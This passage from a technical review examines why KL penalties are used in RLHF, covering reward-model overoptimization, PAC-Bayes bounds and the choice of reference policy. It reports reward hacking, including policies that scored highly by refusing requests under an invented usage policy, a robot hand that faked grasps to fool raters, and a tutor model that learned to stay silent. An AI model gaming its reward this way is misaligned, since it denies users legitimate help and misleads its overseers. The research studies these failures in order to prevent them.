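Suppose V and X are normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The penalized optimum then raises the mean of V by 1/β and the mean of X by 4/β. Only a fifth of the measured improvement is real, but in this example weakening the penalty always increases the true value. The true value rises by 1 at β = 1 (a KL divergence of 2.5 nats) and by 2 at β = 0.5 (10 nats).

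Independence is a strong requirement, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate it. In their counterexample, V is standard normal and the error averages zero for every value of V, with a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses of ordinary quality with a large error. As the score threshold rises, the mean true value of the responses above it approaches 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the responses with V between −1 and 1, selection favours those near 1.) An unbiased, light-tailed error can therefore stop the improvement.

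To find out which case applies in practice, they measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. The distribution of Starling's scores for random sequences was ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that writing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean score by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Still, the catastrophic case looks unlikely for these models. Kwa and colleagues conclude that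 KL regularization alone cannot explain why RLHF works despite misspecified rewards, because light tails give no guarantee when errors and true values are dependent.

### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure systematically how the true reward changes as a policy optimizes a learned one. Human judgments are too expensive for this, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

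The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's score set to zero, two curves fit the gold scores:

- best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model, with larger proxies having a smaller b. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats.

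In the normal example, independent errors waste part of the optimization but never lower the true value. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to patterns that hold in the training data but not outside it. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues give a compatible explanation, which is that responses with large errors tend to have low true value.

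Most of these experiments had no KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient in a separate test, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, much as ending training early would have done. At a given divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurable advantage in gold score. This is consistent with the closed-form optimum, which has the highest learned reward of all policies at its divergence. The penalty steers the policy efficiently toward the learned reward, including its errors. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be sensitive to training settings.

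The experiment does not isolate misspecification from sampling error. The gold labels contained no noise, so the proxies' errors came from limited training data and the proxies' limited size. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, so part of the error was sampling error. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one. Gao and colleagues also note that their setup leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want.

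### Newer studies with larger models

How much do additional labels help? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They first analyse a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. From M comparisons, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most

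σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the familiar one in the square root of KL. The second arises because a learner knows nothing about responses that appear in no comparison, so it can at best pick the best relevant one that does. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, moving more than 8.7 nats away cannot raise the limit.

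The useful distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. With normally distributed rewards, the penalized optimum is σ²/(2β²) nats from the reference policy, so β should fall like 1/√(ln M). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million lowers the best β by a factor of about 1.4, whereas the 1/√n rule from the bandit bounds would lower it by a factor of 32. The labels in this model come from the true reward, so the slow improvement is due to sampling error alone, under the assumption that one response gives no information about another.

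In the experiments, the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached closely followed the predicted √(ln M). A curve in ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but growth proportional to √M or M did not fit any proxy.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories, using language models as judges. A gold judge with 32 billion parameters labelled the data for smaller judges, which compared pairs of new stories during training. Of five penalty coefficients from 0.1 to 0.002, the weakest led to the highest peak gold rating, at 1,122 Elo points compared with 357 for the strongest. But the recorded divergences stayed below 1 nat, and Raychev and colleagues warn that these values had been smoothed and do not establish a safe distance. The result shows that a strong penalty can prevent real improvement close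 to the reference policy, but it does not show what happens further away.

Their other results suggest that a judge's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to its errors during training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, yet policies trained with them had a lower peak rating in seven of eight settings. Larger policies also declined sooner, perhaps because they exploited these judges sooner. The gold rating peaked around step 130 for the largest policy, which had 8 billion parameters, and around step 320 for a policy half that size. Gao and colleagues had found that their two policy sizes peaked at almost the same divergence.

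The gold judge may have been wrong too. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a highly rated policy had the same opening line. When a different, larger model compared a sample of 80 story pairs, it preferred the side with the higher gold ratings in only 42 of them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a clearer case of a gold judge giving undeserved high scores. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label data for judges of up to 14 billion parameters. When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges, proxy scores rose and gold scores fell, as Gao and colleagues had described. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that it supposedly violated, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

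The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark, where a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Liu and colleagues trained without a KL penalty because adding one had not improved performance. More labels from gpt-oss-120b would not have exposed the problem, because that model rated the refusals favorably.

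### A reference policy that is itself a prediction

Even a perfect limit on the KL divergence keeps a policy close only to the reference model. In fine-tuning, that model imitates human writing, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can be close to the imitation without being close to the people it imitates.

Training a model to predict human text keeps KL(humans || model) small. This objective penalizes the model heavily for ruling out something people do, but only slightly for giving a small probability to something they never do. The fine-tuning penalty then keeps KL(policy || model) small. Neither constraint limits KL(policy || humans), which is infinite if the policy ever does something people never do.

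A careful predictor has good reason to leave such probabilities above zero. Suppose people have faced a choice 1,000 times and never taken a certain action. Laplace's rule, a standard Bayesian estimate, gives that action a probability of 1/1,002 the next time. A policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats from the predictor. With a million observations, the divergence is 13.8 nats. The KL penalty for forbidden behaviour grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations, even if the situation is always the same.

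In new situations, more data may not help. Any program that predicts human behaviour can be changed so that it predicts reward-maximizing behaviour after some unprecedented event. The two programs agree on all past data. If the change makes the program Δ bits longer, a Bayesian predictor that favours short programs gives the changed versions a total weight of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy that waits for the event and then maximizes its reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about 0.69 · Δ nats from the predictor. For Δ = 30, this bound is about 21 nats over the policy's whole lifetime.

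This limit does not depend directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that is still unprecedented grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound.

The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run, so Cohen and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real model. They fine-tuned Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher in a conversation with another copy of Mixtral, which played the student. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. They capped the KL divergence over the whole conversation at 10 or 20 nats instead of penalizing it.

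The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and after a few silent turns Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The policy used most of its KL budget at the start, and staying silent after that added little KL divergence. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policy's 89%.

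A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens in one of 22,000 conversations happen in all of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave like this. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an imitation allows behaviour its human sources would avoid. It does not test the more worrying part of the theory, in which a capable system takes advantage of this to escape human control.

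One proposed alternative is a reference policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible predictor assigns to it, and assigns the remaining probability to asking a human for help. If the true human policy is among the plausible ones, a learned policy's KL divergence from this reference is at least as large as its divergence from the human policy, so limiting the first also limits the second. The idea resembles the uncertainty term that pessimistic methods subtract from the reward. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model.

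### Bounded harm, uncertainty terms and fresh labels

Defenders of the penalty can accept much of this and still value it as a limit on damage. If the reference policy does something with probability q, a policy within K nats of it can do the same thing with a probability of at most

(K + ln 2)/ln(1/q)

Under a KL limit of 5 nats, behaviour that the reference policy shows once in a billion responses can occur in at most 27% of responses. If the reference probability is 10⁻²⁰, the limit is 12%. When no single response can lose more than 1 in true reward, the average loss from such behaviour is at most 0.27 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. This argument holds whatever the source of the reward's error. Cohen and colleagues also regard KL as safer than total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. They prove that under a limit on total variation distance,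 only actions that maximize the learned reward gain probability, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

A second reply is to estimate the error directly by training several reward models and lowering the reward wherever they disagree. This works for sampling error because models trained from different random starts tend to extrapolate differently where data are scarce. But if all the models learn from the same mistaken labels, they can agree on a wrong answer. Eisenstein and others concluded in 2023 that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

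Results also depend on the method. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a penalty on the disagreement of three reward models in a summarization task. The resulting policy had a 6% win rate, compared with 60% for the paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model seems unreliable. The paper argues that the KL penalty controls how far a policy moves but treats all directions alike.

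Collecting new labels during training can correct errors that more data of the old kind will not. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers only because the old comparisons contained few of them, comparisons of the new policy's long answers will correct it. That part of the misspecification becomes ordinary sampling error, which shrinks with more such comparisons.

Gao and colleagues use their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each, the gold score rises by b · d · ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would produce 2.4 times the gain in gold score that one round would. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which they did not test. *Rent-Seeking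 Language Models* (2026) studies a related remedy, in which a gold model checks a share of the training responses, and reports that frequent checks reduce the part of the learned reward that true preference does not support.

Fresh labels cannot correct mistakes that the raters make. Gao and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The raters mistook this for a real grasp, so asking them to rate more such attempts would have reinforced the behaviour.

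## Whether the KL in the bounds is the KL in fine-tuning

Using the bandit bounds to justify the fine-tuning penalty requires relating the parameter KL, which compares distributions over decision rules, to the output KL, which compares distributions over responses.

### The output KL is the smaller of the two

Let P and Q be distributions over parameters, and let π_P and π_Q be the policies they produce. In every context x,

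KL(π_Q(·|x) || π_P(·|x)) ≤ KL(Q||P)

This is a case of the data-processing inequality. As *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (2020) explains, applying the same operation to draws from two distributions never makes them easier to tell apart. Here the draws are parameters, and the operation maps them to the action they prescribe in x.

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) gives a short proof that the KL between two distributions over parameters is at least the KL between the resulting distributions over functions. The same proof works for actions. Let Q(a) and P(a) be the total probability that Q and P give to the parameters that prescribe action a. By Jensen's inequality, the average of ln(Q/P) over those parameters, weighted by Q, is at least ln[Q(a)/P(a)]. Averaging over actions then shows that the parameter KL is at least the output KL.

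For example, suppose P is uniform over 1,000 parameter settings, half of which prescribe action A, and Q puts all its probability on one of those 500. The parameter KL is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and the output KL is ln 2, or 0.7 nats.

A PAC-Bayes guarantee weakens as its KL term grows, so it still holds if the KL is overstated. But the output KL can be smaller than the KL the bound requires, so using it can produce a false guarantee.

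Part of the gap is harmless because the risk depends only on the decision rule, and many parameter settings can compute the same rule. The bound therefore stays valid with the KL between distributions over rules. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) explores this approach for neural networks, where rescaling the weights into and out of a neuron can leave the network's output unchanged. Removing this redundancy tightens the bound in principle, but computing the smaller KL and reaching a non-vacuous guarantee is still an open problem.

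A rule assigns an action to every context, while the output KL compares the policies one context at a time. *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* describes the KL between two distributions over functions as the supremum of the joint KL over all finite sets of inputs. A policy that changes a little in many contexts can therefore have a small output KL in every context and a very large KL between the distributions over rules.

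### Ten thousand small changes

If the prior chooses its actions independently in each context, the parameter KL is at least the sum of the output KLs:

KL(Q||P) ≥ Σₓ KL(π_Q(·|x) || π_P(·|x))

The two sides are equal if Q also chooses independently. A change of 0.1 nats in each of 10,000 contexts means a parameter KL of at least 1,000 nats, although the average output KL is 0.1 nats.

An example with purely random rewards shows what goes wrong if one confuses the two KLs. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common contexts and two actions, and the logging policy picks each action half the time. Every reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true value of 0.5. The log holds 100,000 rounds, about ten per context. In each context, the learner finds the action that happened to collect more rewards and raises its probability from 50% to 72%, which gives a KL of 0.1 nats from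 the logging policy.

The new policy's estimated reward is about 0.58. With τ = 0.5, which causes no clipping here, and δ = 0.05, putting 0.1 nats into the Catoni-type bound gives a false guarantee of 0.56. Using the correct 1,000 nats gives a guarantee of 0.45. The learner used the log to make 10,000 separate choices, a number that an average over contexts does not reflect.

Language models have far more contexts. The last stage of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts. If a model moved 5 nats from the reference on each of them, and the prior treated prompts independently, the parameter KL would be at least 155,000 nats. The change-of-measure bound avoids this problem and uses the output KL, but it takes the reward model's error as given, so it doesn't need to account for a search through noisy records.

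### When contexts share parameters

The worst case is when the learner changes its behavior independently in each context. In practice, a learner usually makes one change that affects many contexts, and with a suitable prior, such a change adds little to the KL between posterior and prior.

A bound by Seldin and others, which Flynn and colleagues include in their survey, measures this directly. With N contexts and m actions, its KL term is at most

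N · I + m(ln N + ln m)

where I is the mutual information between context and action, which is zero if the policy treats all contexts alike. In the example with 10,000 contexts and two actions, the second part is 20 nats. For the policy that fits noise, I is about 0.1, so the total is still about 1,000 nats. For a policy that picks action A 72% of the time in every context, I is zero and the total is 20 nats. The two policies have the same output KL from the logging policy.

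Shared weights have the same effect. Suppose a single weight determines how much a softmax policy prefers A in all 10,000 contexts. The prior for this weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the posterior has mean 1 and the same variance, so the parameter KL is 0.5 nats. The probability of A rises from 50% to 70% in each context, which gives an output KL of 0.08 nats per context and about 800 nats in total. This total is no longer a lower limit on the parameter KL, because the prior's choices share a weight and so are no longer independent across contexts.

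London and Sandler's inequality for softmax policies, which limits the output KL by the distance between the new weights w and the logging policy's weights w0, reads

KL(π0(·|x) || π(·|x)) ≤ 2B · ‖w − w0‖

where B is the greatest length of a feature vector. This puts the logging policy first, while fine-tuning puts the new policy first. That difference is harmless, because the inequality holds for any two weight vectors and one can swap them. The inequality also covers contexts missing from the log, whereas a fine-tuning penalty controls only an average over training prompts.

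A small output KL does not imply a small parameter KL. Suppose one feature has the same value for every action in a given context. Changing its weight by 10 does not change the action probabilities, so the output KL is zero, but with a prior variance of 1 the parameter KL grows by 50 nats. A developer who knows only that the output KL is small therefore has no PAC-Bayes certificate.

### How much a nat costs

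In London and Sandler's first objective, the penalty equals 2/[τ(n − 1)] times the part of the parameter KL that depends on the new weights, so each additional nat of KL adds about 2/(τn) to the objective. With τ = 0.1 and n = 100,000, each nat adds about 0.0002.

However, this rate comes from the looser bound that London and Sandler minimize for simplicity. At an estimated reward of 0.6, that bound is vacuous because it only limits the risk to at most about 14. The Catoni-type bound is a better guide. The table shows how much one more nat of KL lowers its guarantee at 10 nats, for the same estimated reward and δ = 0.05.

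| Records | First objective, per nat | Catoni-type bound, per nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| 10 million | 0.000002 | 0.0001 |

The first rate falls like 1/n and the second roughly like 1/√n.

Neither rate is directly comparable to β, the penalty developers apply per nat of output KL. The conversion depends on how contexts share parameters. In the example with 10,000 independent contexts, one nat of average output KL corresponds to 10,000 nats of parameter KL, so a penalty of 0.0002 per nat of parameter KL becomes a β of 2. In the example with a single shared weight, one nat of average output KL corresponds to about 6 nats of parameter KL, so β is about 0.001. For a large neural network, the conversion factor is unknown, so the bounds do not determine β even for a given amount of data.

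The bounds do imply that β should fall as data accumulate, except when every new record brings a new context and records from other contexts give no information about it. The number of contexts then grows as fast as the number of records, so the penalty per nat of average output KL stays constant under the first objective. This case doesn't fit reward models, which are useful only because they generalize. In Aouad and colleagues' model, which also rules out learning about one response from another, the best β still falls, though slowly, as 1/√(ln M) for M comparisons.

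### Coefficients in current practice

Training on one data set with one β is consistent with this, since the right penalty for a given amount of data is a single number. Whether the penalty in fine-tuning is the one in the bounds depends on what developers base that number on.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β and describes 1 as far above the usual range. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares 0.005 with no penalty. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tried 0.1 and 1, found essentially the same results as with no penalty, and used 10 to make the effect visible. These values are only roughly comparable, because reward scales differ and some implementations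 average the divergence over tokens while others sum it. Most of them fall within the wide range set by the two examples, 0.001 to 2, so their size alone neither supports nor refutes a statistical justification.

Several of the reasons developers give for the penalty concern the course of training. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, the penalty moderately slowed a collapse in which responses became shorter and less varied. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, does lower β over time, from 0.005 to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. But this schedule depends on the number of training steps and is meant to preserve entropy, the randomness in the model's choice of words. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with the schedule and to 0.10 with no penalty, and accuracy was about 2% better with the schedule.

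The KL penalty is also used to keep the model from losing abilities it already has. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with β = 0 the objective does not depend on the base model, which can lead to catastrophic forgetting. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the coefficient of its own KL term to 1.0 because larger values hindered learning a chat task and smaller ones allowed mathematical ability to decline.

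Sometimes the penalty makes little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with a standard algorithm and its usual penalty, and 54.0% without the penalty.

Forgetting, loss of entropy and a misspecified reward remain problems however many records the developer has, so they can justify keeping β fixed as data accumulate. Sampling error can justify a fixed β only in the exceptional case where one record gives no information about another.

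### PAC-Bayes bounds for fine-tuned language models

PAC-Bayes theory applies to fine-tuned language models if one uses the KL that it requires. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) centres its prior on the pretrained model, as fine-tuning centres its penalty on a reference model. But the prior is a distribution over policies, and the KL term compares such distributions. That term is hard to keep small for a model with billions of parameters. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) avoids this problem by keeping the parameters fixed and learning only the text of a prompt, for which it obtains non-vacuous bounds.

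*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the performance of models whose parameters change during training. The prior is a distribution over parameter updates to a fixed base model and favours updates with short descriptions. An update that takes C bits to write down has a prior probability of at least 2^(−C), apart from a small correction. The posterior puts all its probability on the update that training produced, so KL(Q||P) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

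A language model also chooses its words at random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues handle it with the Gumbel noise that London and Sandler use for bandits. Once one draws the noise separately, the response is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update. For n training prompts, k responses to each and rewards between 0 and 1, the true average reward V of every update satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

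V ≥ V̂ − (1 + 1/√k) · √{[C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)]/(2n)}

where V̂ is the average reward of the sampled responses. The 1 in the first bracket accounts for having only n prompts, and 1/√k for having only k responses to each. Developers can generate as many responses as they like, so the number of prompts is the main constraint. With 64 responses per prompt, the generation error adds only an eighth to the prompt error.

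The bound contains no KL divergence between output distributions, and it doesn't restrict how training finds the update. Zhu and colleagues use this freedom to train in two stages. They first train a "teacher" from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, without any KL penalty. They then train a "student" from the same base model to imitate the teacher on responses the student writes. This second stage uses a KL divergence between output distributions, but it pulls the student toward the teacher instead of the base model. Training the student adjusts only 3,984 numbers, and a final step rounds each of them to one of five values. The complete update takes up less than a kilobyte.

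The table shows the length of the updates for the four tasks, with the KL term and total margin calculated from the formula at δ = 0.05. The margin includes 0.022 because Zhu and colleagues estimated V̂ from a random sample of 4,096 prompts.

| Task | Prompts | Update, in bits | KL term, in nats | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 5,373 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 2,391 | 0.077 |
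| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 2,588 | 0.083 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 5,554 | 0.060 |

The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, depending on the task, and 6 to 11 points below the student's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

These guarantees depend on extreme compression. The teachers' updates were on average almost 15,000 times less compressible, which suggests a length of roughly 80 million bits. On the mathematics data, an update of that length would give a margin of about 9, while the reward cannot exceed 1. Training the small update directly by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, lowered the guarantee by 15% on average. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown such compression to work for much larger models.

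The students also show how much the two KLs can differ. On the task with the largest gain, accuracy rose by at least 57 points. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL to differences in probability, this requires an average output KL from the base model of at least 2 · 0.57², or 0.65 nats. Summed over the smallest of the four sets of prompts, that minimum is about 285,000 nats, while the largest KL term in the table is 5,554. A guarantee therefore does not require a small output KL, because a short update that applies to all prompts can change the model's behaviour a great deal and still have one.

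Each certificate covers the student's average score from the same checking program on new prompts from the same source. Wrong answers count as correct if the program accepts them. The certificate does not cover the teacher or other kinds of prompts.

For other kinds of prompts, Zhu and colleagues prove a separate bound that uses a fresh set of prompts with checkable answers. This bound has no KL term, because those prompts played no part in choosing the update. With 4,096 fresh prompts and 64 responses to each, the margin is 0.024, less than a quarter of the margin for mathematics in the table. The same bound applies to fresh prompts from the original source, which were plentiful because each training run used at most 12,800 prompts (200 steps of 64), or 3% of the smallest data set. Setting aside some of the unused prompts as a test set would have given a tighter guarantee, even for the uncompressed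 teacher.

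## Whether the reference model collected the data

In the bandit bounds, one policy chose the logged actions and also served as the centre of the prior. Fine-tuning can involve three different distributions over responses:

- the responses that people compared, which train the reward model
- the responses of the reference model, toward which the penalty pulls the policy
- the responses that the policy samples during training

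*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) uses a separate symbol, μ, for the distribution of compared responses. By default μ equals the reference model, but it can be any distribution. Tang and colleagues use one symbol for both the reference model and the source of the comparisons, and add that this source can be a mixture of policies. Developers usually penalize divergence from a single model, so the model in the penalty can differ from the source of the comparisons.

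### Fresh samples and an old reward model

During training, the reward model scores responses that the current policy generates. Their average score estimates the policy's learned reward without importance weights, and developers can make this estimate as precise as they like by sampling more responses. This is the direct method from contextual bandits, so the uncertainty comes from the reward model.

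Many training algorithms do use importance ratios, but for another purpose. The standard objective in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contains the ratio π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that sampled the latest batch. It clips this ratio to a range around 1 and subtracts the KL penalty toward π_ref separately. At this stage, π_old therefore corresponds to the logging policy, and the clipping keeps the new policy near it.

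The penalty toward π_ref needs a different statistical justification, which is that it limits the reward model's error. The change-of-measure inequality provides one if the distance starts from the compared responses:

E_π[e] ≤ mean error under μ + σ · √(2 · KL(π||μ))

Here σ is the scale of the error under μ. The distance in this inequality is related to the one that developers penalize by

KL(π||μ) = KL(π||π_ref) + E_π[ln(π_ref/μ)]

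The last term is zero if the reference model generated the compared responses. It is large if the policy favours responses that the reference model often generates but that are rare in the comparisons.

### Comparisons of the reference model's own responses

In the simplest recipe, the instruction-tuned model writes the responses being compared and also serves as the reference. The coverage argument then applies directly, and the bounds support centring the penalty on this model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the main purpose of the penalty as keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate.

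They also show why more comparisons of the same kind may not be enough. A reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly must trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others, and training favors the responses in its data. With unlimited comparisons, it becomes the best possible fit for the original model's responses, which is generally not the best fit for the current policy's. This part of the error comes from misspecification, so it remains just as strong a reason to stay close to the original model as comparisons accumulate.

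Their remedy applies importance weights to the training of the reward model. Each recorded comparison gets the weight

w = [π(y₊|x) · π(y₋|x)] / [π_ref(y₊|x) · π_ref(y₋|x)]

so that the training loss reflects the responses the current policy would write. The usual cost of importance weighting returns, because their error bound is proportional to the largest weight. If both responses have become 150 times as probable, the weight is 22,500. To keep the variance down, they raise the weights to the power 0.001, which reduces 22,500 to 1.01. After retraining the reward model, they also move the reference to the current policy.

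They tested the components on a summarization task, using a policy with one billion parameters and a larger reward model as the judge. Each row of the table shows how often, in one run, the judge scored the policy's summaries higher than those in the data set.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training with PPO | 59.6% |
| Reset of the optimizer and value estimates only | 60.0% |
| Reference moved, original reward model | 67.5% |
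| Reference moved, reward model reweighted, two stages | 68.6% |
| The same, three stages | 71.7% |

Over three seeds, the full three-stage method averaged 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for standard training. But changing only the reference model produced about two-thirds of the gain in the table. In that variant, the penalty pulled the policy toward a model that had written none of the compared responses. If a match between the reference model and the model that collected the data were decisive, this change should have made the reward model's errors more harmful.

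Moving the reference also weakens the penalty, which no longer counts the distance the policy has already moved. Ackermann and colleagues found that a smaller β improved standard training too, but not as much as their full method did. They don't report whether a smaller β could match the effect of moving the reference alone. The weights are also nearly equal, so reweighting is unlikely to account for much of the result.

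### Comparisons and reward models from elsewhere

Many developers use public comparisons of responses that other models wrote. Suppose there are three kinds of response, and responses of the same kind are interchangeable.

| Kind of response | Reference model | Compared responses | KL from the reference if the policy always writes it | KL from the compared responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 50% | 0.1 | 0.7 |
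| Long | 9% | 1% | 2.4 | 4.6 |
| With code | 1% | 49% | 4.6 | 0.7 |

The usual penalty is almost twice as large for a policy that always writes code as for one that always writes long answers. But the comparisons contain 49 times as many responses with code as long answers, so the reward model was trained on far more evidence about code. The bounds support a penalty here, but it should measure divergence from the distribution of the compared responses.

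Following London and Sandler's method for an unknown logging policy, a developer could build such a penalty by training a language model on all the compared responses, both preferred and rejected, and using it as the reference. However, this model would also imitate the rejected responses. Keeping the policy near it would make the learned reward more reliable without making the policy good.

A compromise is to penalize divergence from both the developer's own model and the fitted one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) derives the exact optimum for such objectives. If reference πᵢ has weight αᵢ and the weights sum to one, the optimal policy is

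π(y|x) ∝ Πᵢ πᵢ(y|x)^αᵢ · exp(r̂(x,y)/β)

KL penalties toward several reference models act like a single penalty toward a geometric mean of those models. Responses pooled from the models follow their ordinary average. Suppose one of two models writes a response with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 10⁻⁷. With equal weights, their ordinary average is about 0.05, so the response is common in the pooled data. Their geometric mean is 0.0001 before normalization, so the penalty pulls the policy toward writing the response rarely. A developer who wants the reference to match the pooled data can fit a single model to it.

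Experiments on the choice of reference have mostly tested whether a stronger model works better. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) replaced the usual reference in DPO with two more capable models. They helped only when they were compatible with the model being tuned, and that compatibility probably came from similar architectures or pretraining data. The tuned model may not resemble the models that wrote the compared responses, so a reference compatible with it may not resemble them either.

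Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, studied a different problem with the reference in DPO. Let Δ be the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The training signal from a comparison is proportional to

1 / (1 + exp[β(Δ_policy − Δ_ref)])

Suppose β is 1, Δ_ref is −3 and Δ_policy is −1. The policy still favours the rejected response, but the signal has already dropped to 0.12 because the policy favours that response less strongly than the reference does. Yuan and colleagues set Δ_ref to zero whenever it is negative, which raises the signal here to 0.73. On two instruction-following benchmarks, this change gave an average relative improvement of 41% over DPO.

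They also measured how often three reference models based on Llama 3 favoured the rejected response. Even the strongest, which had already been trained on preferences, did so in about 45% of comparisons. Their results suggest that a reference works better when it agrees with the labels, but a model fitted to all the compared responses would ignore the labels. A reference trained on the same labels would not be a valid PAC-Bayes prior either. These experiments are therefore evidence about how useful a reference is in training, but they leave the coverage argument largely untested.

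Developers can also borrow the reward model itself. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports experiments that used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with β = 0.05. Reward models with quite different accuracy led to similarly good policies, as long as they shared the policy's lineage and had been trained on similar prompts. Results dropped significantly if either condition failed. The drop was largest for reward models built on a different starting model, and some of the most accurate ones often did not improve the policy at all. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not eliminate the drop.

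The same benchmark accuracy predicted performance well when a reward model only had to pick the best of 16 responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Picking the best of 16 moves a policy at most 1.8 nats from its starting point, so these results fit the view that errors matter more as the policy moves further away. The effect of unfamiliar prompts also fits this view. But the effect of lineage does not follow from the bounds. They depend on the reward model's training data and the size of its errors, and have no term for the model its training started from.

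### New labels in each round

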